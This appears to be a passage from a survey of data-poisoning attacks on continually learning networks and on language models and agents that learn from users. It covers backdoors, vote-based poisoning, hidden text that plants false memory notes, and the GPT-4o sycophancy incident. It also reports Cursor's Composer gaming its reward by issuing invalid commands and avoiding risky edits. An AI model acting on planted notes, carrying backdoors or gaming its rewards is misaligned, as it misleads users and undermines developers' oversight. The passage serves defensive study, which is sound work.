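With all three safeguards, the error rate is close to TENT's without an attack. The last safeguard moves the averaged weights only 0.1% of the way towards the new ones at each step. As in the running-average example, small steps may only delay the drift, so a longer attack could do more damage than it did in these tests.

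### Making a network forget

Other attacks target networks that learn labelled tasks in sequence. In *Data Poisoning Attack Aiming the Vulnerability of Continual Learning*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2022) altered the training images for the last of five tasks to make the network forget a chosen earlier task. They tested EWC and a similar method, synaptic intelligence (SI), on Permuted MNIST and on Split MNIST, where each task has different digits. The table shows the final accuracy on the targeted task.

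| Method and targeted task | Permuted MNIST, no attack | Permuted MNIST, attacked | Split MNIST, no attack | Split MNIST, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC, first task | 90.29% | 60.05% | 43.17% | 38.25% |
| EWC, second task | 94.93% | 56.25% | 74.24% | 55.63% |
| SI, first task | 91.02% | 51.90% | 47.90% | 39.39% |
| SI, second task | 96.05% | 56.18% | 82.42% | 77.67% |

On Permuted MNIST, a network with no protection against forgetting scored 80.59% on the first task, so the attack did more damage than removing EWC. Random noise lowered EWC's score only to 86.57%. The attacked network still learned the new task with about 96% accuracy, so a developer who had deleted the old data would have no sign that anything was wrong.

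The effect on Split MNIST was weaker and less predictable. Digits share many strokes, so an attack on one task also raised or lowered accuracy on others. The attacker needed the trained network and the training data for every task, which few outsiders would have.

*BrainWash* (2024) also aims to erase earlier knowledge but requires less data. The attacker needs only the current task's data and access to the trained network, from which they extract information about earlier tasks.

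An attacker may plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the network give a chosen answer whenever an input contains a certain pattern. The network behaves normally on other inputs, so ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the backdoor. Later training might make the network forget it along with other old knowledge, but *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* (2025) studies backdoors that survive this training. Methods designed to prevent forgetting could help a backdoor survive if they also protect the weights it uses.

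### Poisoning a single task

*Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who supplies the data for one task and knows nothing about the network or the other tasks. The attacker applies ordinary image corruptions, such as blur, and keeps the correct labels. The networks store no images from earlier tasks.

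Pawlak and colleagues split CIFAR-100 into a first task of fifty classes and five more of ten classes each, and poisoned the fourth task. The network used learning without forgetting (LwF), a method that trains it to keep giving its old answers while it learns new classes. Corrupting every image in the poisoned task, 10% of all the training data, reduced final accuracy over all tasks from 48.8% to 39.1%. Corrupting only half of the task's classes reduced it to 39.9%, but lowered accuracy on later tasks by 7.4 points, compared with 1.1 when every image was corrupted. The researchers suggest that this happens because the network learns to distinguish classes by whether their images are corrupted, which doesn't help with later tasks.

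The attack has to corrupt nearly all the images in the classes it affects, and was much less effective when it left a fifth of them clean. With EWC, the same two attacks reduced final accuracy by only 1.0 and 2.1 points, but accuracy was just 33.9% to begin with. Storing old images also helped, although in this experiment those images were always clean.

The developer can't easily detect the attack from validation accuracy, because the validation images for a new task come from the same poisoned source. Pawlak and colleagues propose saving the network before each task, measuring how much its internal activations change during training, and restoring the saved version if the change is unusually large. In a test where 8% of the tasks were poisoned, the detector caught 80% of the tasks with every class corrupted and 60% of those with half the classes corrupted.

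Its overall accuracy was 92.3% and 86.2% in those two tests, whereas a detector that never raised an alarm would have scored 92%. Judging by these figures, about half the alarms in the first test and two-thirds in the second were false. Each false alarm makes the network discard a clean task, so this detector would need to improve before it could safely control updates automatically.

### Which attacks a learner can withstand in theory

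Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, analyse methods that, like EWC, limit how far the weights can move with each task. After task $t$, the new weights are

$$w_t = \arg\min_{w} \Big\{ L_t(w) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(w - w_{t-1})^\top H_t\,(w - w_{t-1}) \Big\}$$

Here $L_t$ is the loss on the current task, and the matrix $H_t$ sets how strongly the old weights resist change in each direction. Over $T$ tasks, the attacker poisons $K$ of them, and $M$ limits the average squared size of each perturbation. The theory classifies attacks in three ways:

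- An attack is frequent if $K$ grows in proportion to $T$, and infrequent if $K$ stays fixed.
- It is bounded if $M$ grows more slowly than $T$, and unbounded if it grows at least as fast.
- It is shifted if the perturbations push in some direction on average, and non-shifted if they average to zero.

Hu and Duan count an attack as defensible if they can guarantee that the model's error still approaches zero as it learns more tasks. They assume that all the clean tasks come from the same distribution.

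| Tasks attacked | Size of each attack | Average push | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Bounded or unbounded | Shifted | None |
| Frequent | Unbounded | Non-shifted | None |
| Infrequent | Unbounded | Either | Error approaches zero |
| Frequent | Bounded | Non-shifted | Error approaches zero |

The proof for shifted attacks uses a learner with one weight, which works just like the running average. Each task gives a noisy measurement $y_t$ of the correct weight $w^*$, and the attacker adds the same amount $\Delta$ to every measurement. The learner keeps a share $c_t$ of its old weight and takes the rest from the new data:

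$$w_t = c_t\,w_{t-1} + (1-c_t)(y_t + \Delta)$$

After $T$ tasks, the expected error is

$$\mathbb{E}[w_T - w^*] = \Delta + (w_0 - w^* - \Delta)\,c_1 c_2 \cdots c_T$$

If the learner keeps updating enough for the product $c_1 c_2 \cdots c_T$ to approach zero, the error approaches $\Delta$. If it updates less than that, it never fully corrects its starting error $w_0 - w^*$, so every choice of $H_t$ leads to one of these two problems.

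In a non-shifted attack, the attacker might add independent noise with variance $M$ to each of the $T$ measurements. Averaging the measurements reduces the variance to $M/T$ at best, which doesn't approach zero if $M$ grows as fast as $T$.

These results are weaker than the table may suggest, because in both proofs the attacker poisons every task. If every measurement has the same $\Delta$ added, no learner could discover the correct weight from the data. The proofs don't show that an attacker who poisons only a tenth of the tasks would defeat every learner, because a different kind of learner could compare the tasks and discard outliers. But limiting an attacker's influence doesn't necessarily reduce the error to zero, as the capped average shows.

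For infrequent attacks, Hu and Duan propose a detector that compares the last two updates, since a single large update could come from a poisoned task or from a clean task that corrects earlier damage. The detector's score removes the influence of everything before the last two tasks. When the score is too high, the learner discards both updates, because either task could be the poisoned one.

For linear models trained on labels the attacker has changed, the remaining error has been proved to be at most proportional to $K^2/T$, where $K$ is the number of attacks and $T$ is the number of tasks. Twice as many attacks therefore require four times as many tasks to reach the same bound. The defence has to store about $3P^2$ numbers for a model with $P$ parameters, or 3 trillion for a network with a million parameters. Approximations can make the storage proportional to $P$.

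For frequent, bounded, non-shifted attacks, the defence sets $H_t$ to make the learner less sensitive in the directions that an attacker would exploit most. It treats every task as if it were poisoned, so the model may learn less efficiently when nobody is attacking. In the special case that Hu and Duan analyse, the error falls in proportion to $1/T$ with both their defence and an EWC-like method, but their defence reduces the part of the error that comes from the attack.

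They also divided CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 into 100 tasks each and poisoned ten of them with shifted attacks. Their detector found all the poisoned tasks, and accuracy on CIFAR-100 stayed close to that of an unattacked model. But the CIFAR-100 attack added 10 to every input feature, which is much easier to notice than a small, persistent shift.

In these experiments, replay with iCaRL did better than EWC under infrequent attacks, because its stored examples were mostly clean and helped the model recover. On CIFAR-100, it did much worse than EWC when the attacker could poison every task with non-shifted noise. Stored examples therefore help only if the developer can keep most of them clean.

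### Whether periodic retraining would be safer

A developer could instead keep the model frozen between releases and retrain it on all the data collected so far. Pawlak and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment is the closest test of this approach, because it compares a network trained on all ten classes at once with one that learned them in sequence from the same poisoned data. They divided the classes into five pairs, poisoned the third pair, and trained the sequential network with Learning without Forgetting (LwF).

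| Training and poisoned data | Poisoned pair | Earlier pairs | Later pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Together, none | 93.6% | 93.4% | 92.4% | 93.1% |
| Together, both classes of the pair | 0.1% | 94.1% | 93.1% | 74.9% |
| Together, one class of the pair | 46.2% | 93.8% | 92.7% | 83.8% |
| In sequence, none | 50.2% | 62.3% | 63.9% | 60.5% |
| In sequence, both classes of the pair | 39.9% | 59.1% | 65.4% | 57.8% |
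| In sequence, one class of the pair | 41.9% | 43.8% | 50.2% | 46.0% |

With joint training on all the data, the unpoisoned classes lost no accuracy, whereas poisoning one class lowered the sequential network's accuracy by 18.5 points on earlier pairs and 13.7 on later ones. But the poisoned classes themselves lost more accuracy under joint training. With both classes corrupted, the jointly trained network recognised almost none of their clean test images, probably because it had learned to identify those classes by the corruption. Its overall accuracy fell by 18.2 points, compared with 2.7 for the sequential network, but remained much higher than the sequential network's.

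Another difference in the running-average example is that keeping old data slows both the attack and the recovery. Suppose the developer has stored 10,000 clean cat images, and the attacker supplies a tenth of the next 1,000. The average of all 11,000 is only 0.55, while the running average without a cap has drifted almost to 6. If the attack then stops, the running average falls below 0.1 after about 410 clean images. The average of the stored data recovers much more slowly unless somebody removes the poisoned images. If the attacker supplies a tenth of the data indefinitely, both averages approach 6.

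Periodic retraining therefore protects best against a short attack on a large, mostly clean dataset. A developer who learns of the attack later can also remove the bad data and retrain. If the model learns from a stream and keeps no data, the developer can only restore a saved version, losing everything the model has learned since. With either approach, screening the incoming data may miss subtle attacks like the correctly labelled one that Nakkiran described.

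## Language models and agents that learn from their users

Most companies that run language models retrain them periodically, but a few update the weights several times a day based on what users do. Many products also keep a text memory. All three practices let people outside the company influence how the model later behaves.

### Which products keep learning

The best-documented product that updates weights from live use is the code editor Cursor, whose Tab model came up earlier. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the training with a simplified reward of 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

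$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) \;=\; p - 0.25$$

Training therefore favours showing a suggestion only when $p$ is above 25%. The update formula is valid only for data from the current version of the model, so after every update the new version has to be released and fresh reactions collected.

Cursor trains Composer, its model for larger programming tasks, in a similar way. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a March 2026 post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle that turns billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from users' sessions into rewards and then adjusts all the model's weights. In a trial with users, the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

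OpenAI retrains its models periodically. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, in about a year. Other products change only what they store. Microsoft (2026) describes the memory of its Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant as a list of saved facts that carries over between conversations.

| Product and date of the statement | What changes | How often | Safeguards the developer describes |
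|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab, September 2025 | Weights | Every 1.5 to 2 hours | None in the announcement |
| Cursor Composer, March 2026 | Weights | Up to every five hours | Automated tests for loss of quality before each release |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, May 2025 | Weights, at each release | Five major updates in about a year | Automated tests, expert testing, safety tests and a trial with a few users |
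| Microsoft 365 Copilot, February 2026 | Saved notes | During use | Filters for known attacks, and users can view and delete notes |

Neither Cursor post mentions any protection against users who deliberately accept bad code.

It is less clear how xAI updates its chatbot, Grok. After Grok made antisemitic posts in 2025, CBS News reported the company's statement that millions of users helped it to "quickly identify and update the model", which could describe ordinary retraining. A retailer's blog post, Basenor's *Grok 4.20 Is Live*, claims that a 2026 version improves every week from real-world use, but this is weak evidence because the claim doesn't come from xAI. The company, now called SpaceXAI, has since bought Cursor. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it trained Grok 4.5 alongside Cursor, but this doesn't show whether Grok's weights now change between releases.

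Companies that don't train their own models can now buy this kind of updating as a service. Inc. Russia reports that Trajectory, a startup with 18 employees, sells a platform that automatically retrains open models on data from a customer's use. Its clients include Nvidia and Harvey, which uses the platform for contract analysis. The founders say people stay in control of the training.

### Tay and the spam filters

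Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users got it to post racist and abusive messages. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack. Some of Tay's worst posts were replies to users who had told it to repeat their words, and a chatbot with the same repeat function would have posted those even if it didn't learn from users. Those posts are therefore not evidence that learning from users is dangerous, though people often cite Tay as a warning about it.

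*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson et al., 2008) gives clearer evidence from an attack on SpamBayes, a spam filter that learns how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate mail. The attacker sends emails containing a very large number of ordinary words. The filter trains on these emails as spam and starts to treat the words as signs of spam, so it blocks legitimate messages that contain them. An attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the filter useless.

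The attacker's emails are spam and are correctly labelled as spam, so more careful labelling wouldn't have prevented this attack. A filter frozen before the attack would have kept delivering legitimate mail, but it would also have missed new kinds of spam.

### Changing a model's answers by voting

A chatbot user has less control than a spammer, because the user can choose a prompt and vote on the answer, but the model writes it. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) asked in *LLM Hypnosis* whether votes alone could still teach a model something false.

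The attacker asks the model to pick at random between a true statement and a false one, and votes for the answer whenever the false one comes up. The randomness matters because the attacker would have nothing to vote for if the model never produced the false statement, and a vote would hardly change the model's behaviour if it always did. When the model gives each statement about half the time, votes can make the false one much more common.

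Hillel and colleagues simulated the attack on open models with 7 billion parameters. They trained the model on 2,000 rated answers, 200 of them from the attacker, and then tested it without the attacker's instructions. One false claim described an invented animal, the "wag", as real. Given a choice between this claim and the truth, the model chose the claim 5% of the time before training and 51% afterwards, or 65% if the attacker had also included the question "What is a wag?" in the prompts. The model's score on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed, so a routine check of its abilities would not have revealed the attack.

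The effect mostly disappeared when the model had to answer in its own words. With up to 5,000 rated answers, as many as 40% of them malicious, it went back to what it had learned before the attack. Even with 5,000 malicious answers out of 10,000, it repeated the false claim only 16% of the time.

Insecure code was easier to plant. After 200 malicious examples, 60% of the model's solutions to open-ended programming tasks switched off a check that protects internet connections from interception. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it's easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to make it contradict what it has learned. For a coding assistant, the insecure code is the more worrying result, because it still works and a programmer may not notice the flaw.

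The attack also depended on the training method. Most of the experiments used a method that learns from separate upvotes and downvotes. The attack was much weaker with another common method, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. With that method, the planted claim appeared in about 11% of two-way choices and 5% of open answers, though Hillel and colleagues call the results of the two methods comparable.

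This was a laboratory demonstration, so it provides little evidence about how many votes a commercial service would count from one account or how it would filter them. If the developer trains on the votes, a false answer can reach every user, whereas a user who tricks a frozen model into giving a false answer is the only one who receives it.

### A fixed number of bad examples

Hillel and colleagues found that the number of malicious examples mattered more than their share of the total, so a large service may not be safe just because a single attacker casts a tiny share of the votes. In a test with fake financial news, mixing 100 malicious examples with 10,000 ordinary ones raised the rate at which the model chose the false headline from 34% to 73%.

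In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the same idea on the documents that a language model first learns from. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave larger models more text, as developers normally do. The poisoned documents created a backdoor that made the model write gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared.

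The backdoor worked in models of every size tested when the training text included 250 poisoned documents, but failed with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text.

Further training on existing models gave similar results. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger phrase. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

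In the earlier example of a running average, the attacker's share of the data determined how far the average moved, because every clean image pulled it back. But clean documents almost never contain the trigger phrase, so training on them does little to weaken the model's response to it. Hillel and colleagues offer a similar explanation for votes: malicious examples all push the model in the same direction, while ordinary feedback is mostly about other things and doesn't cancel their effect.

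The finding has several limits:

- The backdoors were simple. Souly and colleagues don't know whether more complicated behaviour, such as sabotaging a task in particular circumstances, would need more documents.
- The largest model had 13 billion parameters, and nobody can be sure that the pattern continues in much bigger ones.
- They did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a model into a safe assistant.
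- In a separate experiment, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German slowly weakened as the model trained on clean text.

These documents enter the training data before release, so a frozen model is also exposed to this attack, and it will keep any backdoor until its developer replaces the model. A model that keeps training on new text gives attackers more opportunities to add such documents, but it may also lose an old backdoor if the new text is clean.

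### Feedback that misleads without an attacker

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April. On 27 April it responded to the problem by changing the model's standing instructions, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

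The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believes that such votes can favour agreeable answers, and that the new reward and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. We can't tell how much the votes contributed, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback.

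OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. The model did well on automated tests, but none of them measured sycophancy, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, which it later called the wrong decision. Like the new reward, the trial measured whether users approved, and people tend to approve of flattery. OpenAI now says it will block a release over behaviour problems even when the numbers look good.

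A model that never trained on its users' votes would have avoided this source of error. Freezing GPT-4o between releases helped OpenAI recover, because users were reacting to a single large change and the company had a known version to go back to. If a model changes every few hours, the same drift could build up over dozens of small updates. Comparing each version only with the previous one might miss this drift, so the developer would also need to compare against a much older version.

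Cursor found mistakes in its rewards while Composer was learning from live use. In one case, training had ignored any example with an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue one on tasks it was likely to fail and avoided a bad score. In another, it learned to ask the user a question instead of making a risky edit, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The share of replies containing an edit began to fall, and Jackson and colleagues caught the problem through monitoring. They corrected both rewards.

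They argue that this kind of cheating is harder to get away with in live use than in a simulation, because real users complain when their work isn't done. The argument is good when users notice the failure, but weaker for the insecure code in Hillel and colleagues' experiment, since a programmer who accepts code with a hidden flaw rewards the model for writing it.

### False memories

Many language models now work as agents, using tools such as web browsers and file systems to carry out tasks. Many agents keep a text memory, which an attacker can try to corrupt with false notes.

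Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, describe the process with four parts. $M$ is the store of notes, $W$ the part that writes new ones, $R$ the part that retrieves relevant ones, and $G$ the model that answers. When the user makes a request $U$, and later another request $U'$,

$$M' = M \cup W(U, M), \qquad y = G\big(U',\, R(U', M')\big)$$

where $y$ is the later answer. The attack works only if the system stores the false note, retrieves it for a later request, and acts on it.

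In the attack that Pulipaka and colleagues studied, the attacker can't see the model or the assistant's notes, but controls a document or web page that the user asks the assistant to read. The attacker hides text in it to make the assistant record something untrue about the user, such as a preference for a certain brand or a standing wish to send exported files to an outside address. The researchers tested 700 combinations of a document and a false note.

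GPT-5.5 stored the false note in up to 99.8% of tests and Kimi-K2.6 in 95%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 15 of the 200 notes meant to change an agent's actions. When an agent later retrieved a false note, it did what the attacker wanted in 60% to 89% of tests. In one set-up, the attack succeeded at all three stages in 41% to 74% of tests on ordinary conversations and in up to 66% of tests on agents doing related tasks.

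*MemPoison* (2026) reports similar success for attacks on ten agents without defences. False notes changed 55% to 67% of the responses they targeted. Without such notes, the agents completed more than 91% of tasks correctly. Notes that arrived through tools or from other agents did more damage than notes from the user.

Some earlier results probably overstate the danger. One attack reportedly stored its false notes more than 95% of the time and usually succeeded more than 70% of the time, but *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) objects that the tests mostly used idealised conditions. Other attacks assume that the attacker can get into the memory store or the user's account. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) considers it more realistic for an agent to pick up false information through its tools and save it during normal work, which is close to what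 Pulipaka and colleagues tested.

Defences are at an early stage. Filters that look for harmful content tend to miss these notes, because a false preference or an altered reference to a database looks like any other entry. Some attacks use several notes that cause harm only when the agent retrieves them together, so checking each note separately may not help. Pulipaka and colleagues found that some defences reduced the number of false notes stored, but not reliably across models or against attacks adapted to the defences.

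*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that agents perform better on long tasks when they store and retrieve notes more readily, but that this also gives attackers more ways in. An agent that stored and retrieved less would therefore be less exposed to attack but also less useful. The paper adds that existing defences against prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that a model reads) only partly cover attacks on memory.

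People outside the laboratory have already tried to plant such notes. Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 different prompts in links sent by email that told an assistant to remember a company as a trusted source or to recommend it. The links often sat behind a button offering to summarise a page with AI, and ready-made software for adding such buttons to a website was freely available. The prompts came from 31 companies, all of them real businesses promoting themselves. (The entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), mentions more than 50 companies, which seems to confuse the companies with the prompts.)

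Microsoft doesn't report how many of these attempts succeeded. Results differed between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported. The recorded cases are much milder than those in the experiments, since the companies wanted recommendations and weren't trying to steal files. But some prompts promoted health and financial sites, where biased advice could do serious harm.

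A malicious web page can mislead a model that has no memory, but the effect ends with the conversation. If the model saves a false note from the page in memory, the effect lasts into later conversations. Unlike a change to the weights, the note affects only the people or agents who share that memory, and someone who finds it can delete it. Few users are likely to look for it, because the model's answers may seem reasonable.

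### Agents that become less safe with experience

An agent may also store lessons from its own work, such as a summary of what succeeded, and use them on later tasks. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) tested whether this affects safety even when every task is harmless. Agents built up experience in a simulated household, and every 20 steps the experiment measured the success rate of attempts to make them behave unsafely.

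That rate rose sharply at the start and stayed high. None of the models returned to its original level of safety, and in runs of more than 800 steps safety kept declining. The stored lessons contained no unsafe instructions. Safety may have declined because nearly all the lessons were examples of completing a task, which would give an agent many precedents for carrying on and few for refusing.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found a different pattern in one test, where an agent's safety stayed stable for many rounds and then collapsed at round 60, apparently because of particular events in its experience. The paper also describes agents that relied on shortcuts associated with past success. For example, a customer-service agent whose refunds had earned good ratings might start refunding people who hadn't asked.

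The two patterns call for different tests, because a developer who checks an agent after its first few dozen tasks would probably catch an early decline but could miss a later collapse. Both results come from simulations, and neither needed an attacker. Training on harmless data can affect weights in a similar way. Chan cites earlier work in which ordinary fine-tuning weakened a language model's safety training.

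If an agent's weights are frozen and its lessons are stored separately, the developer can clear the lessons and get back the agent that people tested. This also erases the useful lessons, and the agent may decline again as it gathers new experience.
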